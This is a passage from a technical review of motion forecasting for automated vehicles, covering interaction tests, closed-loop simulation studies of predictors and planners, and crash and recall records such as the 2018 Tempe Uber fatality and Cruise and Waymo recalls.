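A model that accounts for interaction should change its forecast when a relevant road user is removed from the scene, but not when an irrelevant one is. Testing this requires knowing which road users are relevant. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people watch 20-second Waymo recordings and mark everyone who influenced the driver of the recording vehicle. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them marked it. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. Cyclists were the most likely to be relevant and pedestrians the least likely, probably because many pedestrians were on pavements.

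The researchers then deleted the road users the driver had ignored and had three types of model, including Scene Transformer, forecast the recording vehicle's path again. The forecasts should have stayed the same, but the error changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of its original size. These averages count decreases as well as increases, so they measure how unstable the forecasts were rather than how much worse they became. The error barely changed in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than a metre. In one, Scene Transformer stopped predicting the right turn that the driver went on to make.

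Even more surprisingly, deleting the relevant road users often reduced the error of MultiPath++, one of the models tested. If a driver is waiting for a pedestrian, a forecast made without the pedestrian should wrongly show the car driving on, which would increase the error. At least in those scenes, the model was probably not using the relevant road users the way the driver did.

A model can have good reason to respond to road users labelled irrelevant. In a queue, the labellers marked only the car directly ahead as relevant, although the car at the front may be the first to brake. Cars moving off at a junction can also help a model infer the state of the traffic lights. Removing 87% of the road users also creates unusually empty scenes, and MultiPath++ was less affected when the researchers removed fewer. The most accurate model was not always the most stable. Models became more stable when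 they were trained on more data, or on scenes with irrelevant road users randomly deleted.

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, moved road users slightly instead of deleting them. They took six models of pedestrian movement designed to represent interaction, and searched for small changes to one person's past path that would make the model forecast a collision. Each step of the search adjusted the path to bring two people's forecast paths closer together, until they collided or the search had made 100 attempts. The researchers limited the change in each past position to about 20 centimetres because real systems for locating people have larger average errors.

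In one example, a change of less than 5 centimetres turned a reasonable forecast into one with a collision. The models' heavy dependence on the last few observed positions helps to explain this. If positions are 0.4 seconds apart, moving the last one by 5 centimetres changes the apparent walking speed by 0.125 m/s, which adds up to 0.6 metres over 4.8 seconds. A constant-velocity model would make the same mistake, but a model that had learned how people avoid one another should correct for it, because pedestrians on a collision course normally adjust their paths.

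This kind of search looks for the worst case, so it can prove that a failure is possible but can't measure how often ordinary sensor noise would cause it. The collisions were between pedestrians, and the tests did not cover how people respond to cars. Changes that caused errors in one model often caused errors in others, which suggests that the models share a weakness. Adding such examples to the training data made the forecasts more resistant to them.

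### Forecasting who goes first

The tests so far measure how a forecast changes, but not whether it gets the outcome of an encounter right. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) checks this by comparing the forecast order in which two road users pass a shared point with the real order. "Mode collapse" is the failure to forecast outcomes that could still happen, which here means that all of a model's forecasts have the same road user going first although the other still could.

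To determine the order from two paths, the researchers track the direction from one car to the other. Suppose a northbound car and an eastbound car are each 10 metres short of the point where their paths cross. Seen from the eastbound car, the northbound car is to the south-east. If the northbound car goes first and the other waits, it ends up to the north-east, so the direction has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If the eastbound car goes first, the waiting northbound car ends up to its south-west, and the direction has turned 90 degrees clockwise. In symbols, the total rotation is

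Δθ = Σₜ (αₜ₊₁ − αₜ),

where αₜ is the direction at time t. A positive total is anticlockwise and a negative one is clockwise.

The advantage of this method is that a forecast can have the right order even if its predicted positions are inaccurate. But the method assigns every pair of paths one order or the other, however small the rotation, so a forecast in which both cars stop or collide can still count as correct.

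Forecasting the cars' order is useful only while both orders are still possible. At each time step, Hugenholtz and colleagues ran two simulations along the cars' recorded paths, one in which the first car sped up and the second slowed down, and one in which they did the reverse. They counted both orders as possible if neither simulation ended in a collision. They scored forecasts up to the last time step that met this condition, starting no more than six seconds before it.

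The simulated cars could brake at no more than 1.47 m/s², a comfortable rate. At that rate, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 34 metres to stop, compared with about 8 metres if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². So an order that the method treats as settled could still change in an emergency.

The researchers applied the method to nuScenes. Of 16,756 pairs of road users recorded at the same time, only 351, or 2.1%, started on separate paths and then reached a shared stretch within six seconds of each other. The test set contained 41 of these pairs. On these, the researchers compared AgentFormer, a constant-velocity model, and a reference model given the true paths but not the speeds. The reference model combined steady driving, speeding up and slowing down to cover as many orders of arrival as possible.

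| Measure, 6-second horizon | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per scene | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Likeliest forecast has the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Any forecast has the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| All forecasts miss a possible order | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| ADE of the likeliest forecast | 3.88 m | 3.64 m | 3.84 m |
| JADE | 2.86 m | 3.64 m | 3.56 m |

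The percentages are shares of the time steps at which both orders were possible. The distance errors cover all the test scenes, not only the 41 pairs.

AgentFormer's most likely forecast had the two cars in the right order less often than a constant-velocity model did, which simply extrapolates each car's speed and heading. At the last moment when both orders were possible, AgentFormer's most likely forecast was wrong for four of the 41 pairs, and the constant-velocity model was wrong for one. For two of AgentFormer's four errors, none of its five forecasts had the right order. In one encounter, its most likely forecast had the right order for three seconds, switched to the wrong one for two time steps, and switched back 1.5 seconds before only one order was possible.

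AgentFormer nevertheless had the lowest JADE. Comparing it with constant velocity on this measure is unfair, because JADE uses the best of AgentFormer's five forecasts, while constant velocity made only one. When each model had one forecast, constant velocity had the lower error. The comparison with the reference model is fairer, since both made five forecasts. The reference model always included the right order, but its JADE was 0.70 metres higher than AgentFormer's. A low joint distance error therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's forecasts cover who might go first.

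The 69.8% figure also needs careful interpretation, because an order can be physically possible but so unlikely that leaving it out may be reasonable. Hugenholtz and colleagues found that AgentFormer left out more orders as the encounter approached, when the remaining alternative was usually improbable. In busy scenes, five forecasts cannot cover every combination. AgentFormer left out the order that actually occurred at 10.7% of time steps, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

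With only 41 pairs, a few encounters could account for the gap between 74.0% and 80.6%, especially because successive time steps in the same encounter are not independent. Only six pairs allowed forecasts from a full six seconds before the order was settled. The researchers used a version of AgentFormer that forecasts only vehicles, so the results do not cover a car meeting a cyclist or a pedestrian. AgentFormer also dates from 2021, and newer models may do better. The researchers also tested the Categorical Traffic Transformer, but could not reproduce its published performance and do not regard their results for it as representative.

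### Rarely needed or not learned

These tests may mean that forecasts rarely need to account for interaction. Few road users affect any given driver, and even when two cars are about to cross paths, their current speeds and headings usually show which will go first. The basketball results support this, because a model that ignored neighbours in ordinary traffic used them there, where they mattered more.

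The other reading is that models fail to learn interaction that is present in the data. The joint loss term that Weng and colleagues added to AgentFormer reduced predicted collisions without changing the network or the recordings, so the model had not learned all it could from the original training. The results of Roelofs and colleagues also fit this reading, since a driver would not change course because a parked car disappeared from the far side of the road.

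The average errors do not distinguish between the two. Suppose interaction matters for 2% of road users, and a model that has learned it perfectly reduces the error in their forecasts by 1 metre. The average error over all road users then falls by only 2 centimetres, about as much as in the Euro-PVI test.

The two readings are compatible, and together they probably explain the results best. Because interaction rarely changes the outcome, a model can reach a low training loss almost without modelling it, so training does little to make the model learn it. The model then predicts most traffic well but may fail in the few encounters where it is still unsettled who will go first and current speeds are a poor guide. Accuracy in most encounters is of little use to a planner if the errors are concentrated in these few.

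A more decisive test would combine two existing designs. Researchers would train the same model with and without neighbours, as Mészáros did, and compare how often each version forecasts the right passing order while both orders are possible. This would need many more encounters than nuScenes contains, including some with pedestrians and cyclists. Hugenholtz and colleagues suggest using drone recordings of intersections, which would show both road users for longer before they meet. They add that researchers would have to let a planner drive using the forecasts in simulation to find out how dangerous a wrong or missing order is.

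## Simulated driving with different predictors

Recorded traffic cannot show what happens when a car acts on a forecast. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a cyclist is waiting for a gap. If the predictor (the forecasting model) predicts that the cyclist will set off, the planner slows the car, the gap widens, and the cyclist sets off. If it predicts that the cyclist will wait, the car keeps its speed and the cyclist waits. Either forecast can turn out to be right partly because the car acted on it.

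In a closed-loop test, a planner uses a predictor's forecasts to drive a simulated car. At each step, the predictor forecasts how the other road users will move, the planner chooses a path, and the simulator moves everyone. The next forecast starts from the new scene, even if a small error has taken the car somewhere the recorded driver never went. Researchers can swap predictors while keeping the same planner and compare how the car drives.

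The other road users may be replayed or reactive. Replayed road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, as in ROSA's simulation. Reactive ones adjust to the car according to fixed rules or a learned model.

### Error on fixed data and error while driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulated car. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity model to HiVT, a Transformer that uses a map, and all are now dated. Two other predictors were too slow to use for driving. The simulator placed pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles at random on real street maps, and the car had to follow a 50-metre route through them. The car drove 50 scenarios with each predictor in each experiment.

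The simpler planner, RVO, treats one forecast as certain. The other, DESPOT, searches many possible futures and accounts for uncertainty and for how other people respond to the car. Both planners controlled only the car's speed, and a separate rule handled the steering.

The researchers trained the predictors on data from the same simulator and measured each one's average error twice, first on fixed data and then while the car was driving on its forecasts. If accuracy determined driving quality, the correlation between error and driving score would be close to −1. The published figures imply these correlations:

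| Where the error was measured | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| While driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Prediction error on fixed data did not track driving quality when the car used the RVO planner. With the DESPOT planner, the car tended to drive better with less accurate predictors. Tran and colleagues do not believe that inaccuracy helps, and a correlation across eight predictors is very uncertain. Error measured while driving tracked driving quality much more closely.

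The researchers attribute 77.0% of the discrepancy with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT to the difference between fixed data and driving. For DESPOT, the correlation of +0.65 is 1.65 away from −1, and measuring the error while driving brings it 1.16 closer, which is 70.3% of the distance. With RVO, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one alone closed 70% of the distance, so the two effects must overlap and the percentages can't be read as shares of a whole.

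The stronger correlation also does not prove that accurate forecasts caused the better driving. A car that drives smoothly gives the people around it less reason to stop or swerve, so their paths are easier to forecast.

The driving score is the average of safety, speed and comfort, each rescaled from 0 to 1. DESPOT rarely caused a collision, so the safety part measures how often anyone came within a metre of the car. A predictor that made the car drive faster could therefore outrank one that kept it further from people.

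Computing time also affected the scores. With DESPOT and the simulation running at real speed, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT 0.616. HiVT took 24 milliseconds per forecast, against one millisecond for constant velocity, which left the planner less time to search. When the researchers ran the simulation 30 times slower, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT 0.753, so HiVT's slowness accounted for most of its disadvantage.

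Da and colleagues compared prediction error with driving quality across scenes instead of across predictors, using 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes and three Transformer predictors. For each predictor, the car scored somewhat better in scenes with larger errors, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. Speed may explain this, since fast traffic produces larger errors in metres and also lets the car make good progress. Error had almost no correlation with collisions. Better scores on the researchers' own measure, which combines error with the spread of the forecasts, went with better driving, but the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.27.

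Tests on recordings can predict closed-loop driving better when they score more than distance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight planners on NAVSIM, which uses recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, but NAVSIM's collision score, the part most relevant to safety, had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving.

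### Two planners in fifty scenes

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested newer predictors on 50 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with its own simulator. Most nuPlan scenes involve little interaction, so they chose ones where the car and another road user would have reached the same place within three seconds of each other. The 15-second scenes include merges, lane changes, intersections and pedestrian crossings. The other road users moved as recorded, so the conditions were the same for every predictor.

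The simpler planner uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares different plans for different forecasts. These plans all start the same way, so the planner can delay choosing between them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, 25 metres from a crossing, and a cyclist will probably stop but may ride across. A planner that uses only the more likely forecast keeps its speed. If it becomes clear after two seconds that the cyclist is riding across, the car is 9 metres away and has to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop in time. A contingency planner that must be able to stop at a gentle 2 m/s² can keep its speed for only one second. The car is then 17 metres away and needs 16 metres to stop, so it begins to slow unless the cyclist has clearly stopped.

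The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. A scene scores zero if the car is at fault in a collision or covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered, so a planner cannot score well by simply stopping.

The table gives each predictor's error on recordings from the datasets used for training (minADE for the best of six forecasts), followed by its driving results.

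| Predictor | minADE | Collisions, simpler planner | Score, simpler planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
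| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 or 3.89 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The "Mini" models are smaller versions of the others, and MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR. The last row covers both constant velocity (3.89 metres) and a set of six simple variations in turning and braking (2.23 metres).

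With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini scored higher than the more accurate Wayformer. MTR-Mini had one collision in 50 scenes and Wayformer had three. If only collisions led to a score of zero, Wayformer averaged 0.89 in the scenes without a collision and MTR-Mini 0.87, so the two extra collisions decided the ranking. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have overfitted, learning details of the benchmark data that do not help with driving, but with so few collisions this remains a hypothesis.

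The planner's effect is much clearer. Over the eight rows, the simpler planner had 55 collisions in 400 runs and the contingency planner had 19. The contingency planner had fewer collisions in every row. Part of the reason may be caution, since its average speed was 6% to 16% lower.

Prediction accuracy still mattered to some extent. With the contingency planner, every learned predictor scored higher than the simple motion rules. Bouzidi and colleagues found that this planner kept driving well until the prediction error, measured during the simulation, reached about 1.3 metres. Errors in the simulation were considerably higher than on nuPlan recordings in general. For MTR-Mini, the error was 0.98 metres instead of 0.64, partly because the selected scenes were harder.

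### Why perfect forecasts do not prevent collisions

Even with perfect forecasts, the simpler planner collided in six of the 50 scenes. The forecasts were perfect because the other road users replayed their recorded movements, so the planning caused the collisions. This planner weighs closeness to others against progress and smoothness, so it can accept a small gap in exchange for progress. Given the same forecasts, the contingency planner had one collision.

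Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, found a similar problem in planners built to work closely with a predictor. They ran each planner with its usual forecasts, with perfect ones and with none, and perfect forecasts did not improve the driving. In one scene, the car had to cross an intersection while a pedestrian was crossing. A planner called DTPP avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast but hit them when it was given their true future path. DTPP had possibly learned to judge plans using imperfect forecasts, and misjudged them when the forecasts were unlike those it had learned from.

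The researchers concluded that the planners often had no good path to choose. To fix this, they generated a wider range of realistic paths, including lane changes, and used forecasts mainly to rule out collisions.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study of driving models that form their own internal forecasts of nearby vehicles, gives opposing evidence. When the researchers replaced wrong forecasts with correct ones, the models often changed route or speed and planned more safely. In near-collisions, however, the models detected critical vehicles too late. Better forecasts can therefore help if they arrive in time and the planner uses them properly.

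### Whether steady forecasts help

A predictor in a moving car makes a new forecast many times a second. If its forecasts for a cyclist alternate between stopping and riding on, a planner that follows each one will brake and accelerate unnecessarily. Researchers call the steadiness of successive forecasts temporal consistency. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* warns that abrupt changes in forecasts can cause significant problems for planning and that standard tests on recordings do not detect them.

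The two simulation studies disagree about how much this matters. Tran and colleagues expected steadiness to affect driving but found only a weak correlation with both planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for their simpler planner and much less for the contingency planner. They measured it as

|x̂(t, N) − x̂(t + 1, N − 1)| / v,

where x̂(t, N) is the position that the forecast made at step t gives for N steps later, and v is the road user's speed. Both terms refer to the same future moment, so the measure is zero if the new forecast agrees with the old one. The average was 2.6 to 3.2 for the MTR and Wayformer models and 5.5 to 6.1 for the AutoBot models, which also had the lowest scores with the simpler planner. (For a cyclist at 5 m/s, a value of 2.6 would be a jump of 13 metres between consecutive forecasts. Slow road users, for whom v is small, probably account for much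 of the average.)

Differences between the planners may explain the disagreement. Bouzidi and colleagues' simpler planner plans a whole path around the most likely forecast, and has trouble settling on a solution when that forecast keeps changing. Such changes may affect Tran and colleagues' planners less, because RVO carries nothing over from one step to the next and DESPOT already considers many futures. A contingency planner is also less affected when two forecasts keep swapping places as the most probable, because it has a plan for each.

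Neither study isolates the effect of steadiness. The AutoBot models also gave the true path a much lower probability than the other learned models did, which could have harmed the driving. Steadiness is not always good, either. The simple motion rules were the steadiest of the imperfect predictors, at just over 1.0, yet they had the most collisions when used with the simpler planner. A penalty for changing forecasts could teach a model to respond late when a cyclist starts to brake. A better test would be to smooth one model's forecasts by different amounts and compare the driving.

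### A planner that did better with marginal forecasts

In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues found that their planner did better with marginal forecasts than with joint ones on all four sets of scenes in the comparison. The table gives nuPlan scores out of 100.

| Scenes | Marginal forecasts | Joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, mostly routine | 89.79 | 81.85 |
| Test14-random | 90.92 | 82.27 |
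| Test14-hard | 79.57 | 70.92 |
| interPlan, difficult scenes made by hand | 55.59 | 49.37 |

The researchers' explanation is that a joint forecast already fixes how everyone will interact. If the car is trying to merge in front of a van and the joint forecast has the van closing the gap, the planner has to work with that outcome. A marginal forecast includes both a path on which the van closes the gap and one on which it slows down, so the planner can use the repeated adjustments described earlier to work out which path fits its plan to merge.

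The planner therefore adds the dependence between road users itself, so the result does not show that dependence is unimportant.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of joint forecasting, because the two predictors are different networks. The marginal predictor, LAformer, emphasizes lane information, while the joint one is a simplified GameFormer without the later stages that refine interactions. The joint version lost about as many points in routine scenes as in difficult ones. If early commitment to one interaction were the cause, it should do more harm where there is more interaction, so the joint version may have just been a weaker predictor. Training the same network once with a marginal loss and once with a joint loss, as Ngiam and colleagues did for Scene Transformer, would separate the two explanations.

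The order of the adjustments also affected the result. The planner normally updates the car first, so that the others adapt to it, and updating the car last lowered the score considerably. Assuming that others will adapt helps in a simulator where traffic gives way, but it can make the planner overconfident on a real road. The planner's confidence estimate is meant to limit this risk, and it improved the time-to-collision score, most clearly in lane changes.

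### Replayed and reactive traffic

Replayed traffic is realistic only while the car stays close to what the recorded driver did. If the car brakes earlier, the vehicle behind may drive into it. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake for the car. They tested four end-to-end planners, which plan directly from sensor data such as camera images.

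| Collisions in 656 episodes | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions that were not the car's fault disappeared. In replayed traffic, 98% of these had been rear-end collisions. The increase in collisions that were the car's fault could be due to chance. This partly supports the use of replay by Bouzidi and colleagues, whose collision rate counts only collisions that were the car's fault. But replay cannot show whether a cyclist would have stopped for the car or a driver would have made room.

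Reactive traffic can be unrealistic too. In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that makes them accelerate to a target speed unless they get too close to the vehicle ahead. They stay in the middle of the lane and don't make room for a car trying to merge. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a model learned from recordings, and the simulated times to collision were then much closer to those in real traffic. Only the vehicles most relevant to the car being tested react. The rest repeat their recorded movements, which saves computation and keeps the traffic closer to the real data.

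The choice of simulated traffic can change which planner scores higher. *Driving is a Game* compares its planner, which models interaction, with SPDM, which chooses from the same kind of paths but assumes that others keep a constant velocity. On 30 difficult lane-change scenes with rule-based traffic, SPDM scored 84.07 and the interaction planner 81.17. The rule-based vehicles moved almost as a constant-velocity model predicts, at least over the tenth of a second before the next update, so a planner gained little from a more sophisticated forecast. With learned traffic, SPDM scored 63.40 and the interaction planner 70.03. The interaction planner also kept a safe time to collision in 26 of these 30 scenes, compared with 20 for SPDM.

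A learned traffic model is also a forecasting model, and it may be wrong in the same situations as the car's predictor. Researchers have begun to test these simulators. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,636 scenarios in which the automated vehicle departs from the recording, and checks whether the simulated road users respond without colliding, breaking the rules of the map or moving in impossible ways. These checks show whether a response is feasible, but not whether real people would respond that way.

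### Pedestrians and cyclists who react

"Reactive" traffic often means that only the vehicles react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, says they left vulnerable road users non-reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Pedestrians in nuPlan's standard reactive mode therefore replay their recorded movements. The pedestrian whom DTPP hit could not have stopped or stepped back, although a real person might have.

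The gap remains in some newer work. Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, trained a Transformer to run an intersection for more than an hour of simulated time. Their design lets pedestrians influence the vehicles, but the model does not predict how the pedestrians themselves behave.

*AETHER*, published in November 2026, includes pedestrians and riders who respond to the car. A pedestrian at the kerb has a rate λ of stepping into the road, and the chance of doing so within a time Δt is

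1 − exp(−λΔt).

If a simulated pedestrian's rate of stepping out is 0.2 per second, the chance of stepping out in the next second is 18%. At 1 per second, it is 63%. The rate depends on the gap to the most critical approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb, and walking speed. The pedestrian reacts, after a delay, only to what vehicles are doing now, and can hesitate, run or retreat once in the road. Riders choose between yielding, stopping and braking in a similar way.

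Li and colleagues fitted most of this model to recordings of pedestrians entering the road in nuScenes, and it predicted the timing of other entries better than a constant entry rate did. When the researchers changed how the car drove in tests, the simulated pedestrians always reacted. When the car yielded, the pedestrians set off earlier in 92% of cases. They collided with the car in 0.8% of the tests, compared with 10% to 23% for two older methods that model people as repelling or steering around one another.

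However, the recordings contained few cases of a vehicle yielding, so the researchers themselves set how strongly yielding affects pedestrians. The test therefore relies partly on an assumption about one of the main things it should measure. The simulated pedestrians also always notice the car, which makes it look safer than it would be among people who are distracted or cannot see it. The simulator does not yet include traffic lights, and the researchers have not tested whether its reactive traffic matches real driving.

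The collision totals for *AETHER* do not separate pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles, and none of the four planners has a predictor that can be swapped for another. The results therefore cannot show whether a joint model would make the car safer around pedestrians and cyclists. Of the simulations described here, only the one by Tran and colleagues compares separate predictors in traffic where pedestrians and cyclists also respond. Repeating it with current joint and marginal models, and counting collisions for each class of road user, would be a more direct test.

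## Crashes, recalls and injury rates on public roads

In the United States, several kinds of public record show what happens when automated cars drive among people who react to them. Crash investigators reconstruct individual crashes, occasionally including what the software predicted at each moment. Recall reports are the companies' own accounts, although the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them. Waymo, the largest operator, compares its injury rates with those of human drivers.

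### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published the software's second-by-second data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

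To forecast paths, Uber's software first assigned each detected object a class, and most classes came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's past positions to produce possible paths. But if the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again. An object of unknown class had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

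The table summarises the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
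| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds ahead and tracked her until the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When her class stayed the same long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the road, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles.

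The road layout in the report suggests she was walking at about 1.6 m/s. With unbroken tracking, even a constant-velocity model would probably have forecast that she would cross the car's lane. Under the earlier emergency-stop assumptions (a one-second delay, then braking at 6 m/s²), the car needed about 53 metres to stop. It therefore had to start reacting about 2.7 seconds before impact, when the software was still switching between classes.

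The woman was walking at 1.6 m/s, so she moved only about 4 metres in the last 2.6 seconds. A forecast made at the start of those 2.6 seconds treated her as stationary, so its final error was also about 4 metres. An error of that size would barely change the average for a busy dataset.

The forecast was only one of several failures. Once the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The impact speed was 39 mph (63 km/h). Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced it to roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

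Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but in those 17 this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

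The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. They also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limits, including the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

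After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it, and to brake even when braking could reduce the impact but not prevent it. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is the company's estimate for a case its engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how the new software would handle a different unexpected situation.

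A joint model would not necessarily have helped, because the software's error was in forecasting one person's movement, not in relating it to anyone else's. A model that shared information among all road users would have made the same mistake if it had lost their past positions each time it reclassified them.

### Recalls that blame a forecast

A recall of automated driving software usually means that the company updates its own fleet. Three US recalls between 2022 and 2024 involved wrong forecasts, all of them about other vehicles rather than pedestrians or cyclists.

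On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company at the time, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Reuters reported that two people were injured (Shepardson, 2022).

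The oncoming driver had two plausible options. The lane markings made turning right the more likely one, but the vehicle's speed was evidence against it. A turn with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or about 21 m/s². That is roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. A planner that accounted for both options, like the contingency planner in the previous section, might have avoided stopping where it did, but the filing does not contain enough detail to test this.

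Cruise argued that the car had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. It also quoted the police finding that the other driver was most at fault. That finding does not rule out a prediction error, and in the same document Cruise accepted that its software might not have "correctly predicted" the other car's sudden change of path. Shepardson reported that federal regulators also described the problem as an incorrect prediction.

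Cruise wrote that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. The 80 vehicles with the affected software received an update in July 2022. The company determined that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

The next recall followed a collision with an articulated bus on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

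The two halves of a bus move together, so it is normally sensible to forecast one from the other. In this crash, the software relied on an outdated forecast of the half it could not see, even though the half directly in front of the car was slowing down. Modelling dependence can therefore pass an error from one forecast to another on the road, as it can in a step-by-step Transformer. Cruise had introduced the fault in a January software release and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

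On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion, and NHTSA (2024) described the defect similarly. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

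A towed pickup follows the tow truck, whichever way its own wheels or bonnet point. A model that represents the link between the two vehicles should forecast the pickup's path better than one that treats it as independent. Waymo did not publish the wrong forecast, though, so it is unclear whether failing to represent that link caused the error. The second collision points to another difference from human driving, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a second human driver might well have steered round the pickup.

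Most recalls and investigations provide less clear evidence about forecasting. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its warning lights were still flashing. The software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way. The error was in deciding what the car should do, not in forecasting where someone would go. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, November 2026) reported that the regulator was questioning whether the software update had worked. A company's statement that a problem will not recur is therefore weaker evidence than its cars' later record.

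Avride, another operator, recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because they might change lanes or merge without yielding or leaving a safe distance. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, links the recall to an investigation into 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. A car can fail to yield because it wrongly forecasts that others will make room, because it never detected them, or because its planner accepts small gaps. The register's summary does not include the cause, so the recall is not evidence of bad forecasting.

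### Hidden people and other drivers' actions

In several collisions involving pedestrians or cyclists, the automated car had little or no past movement from which to forecast the person's path.

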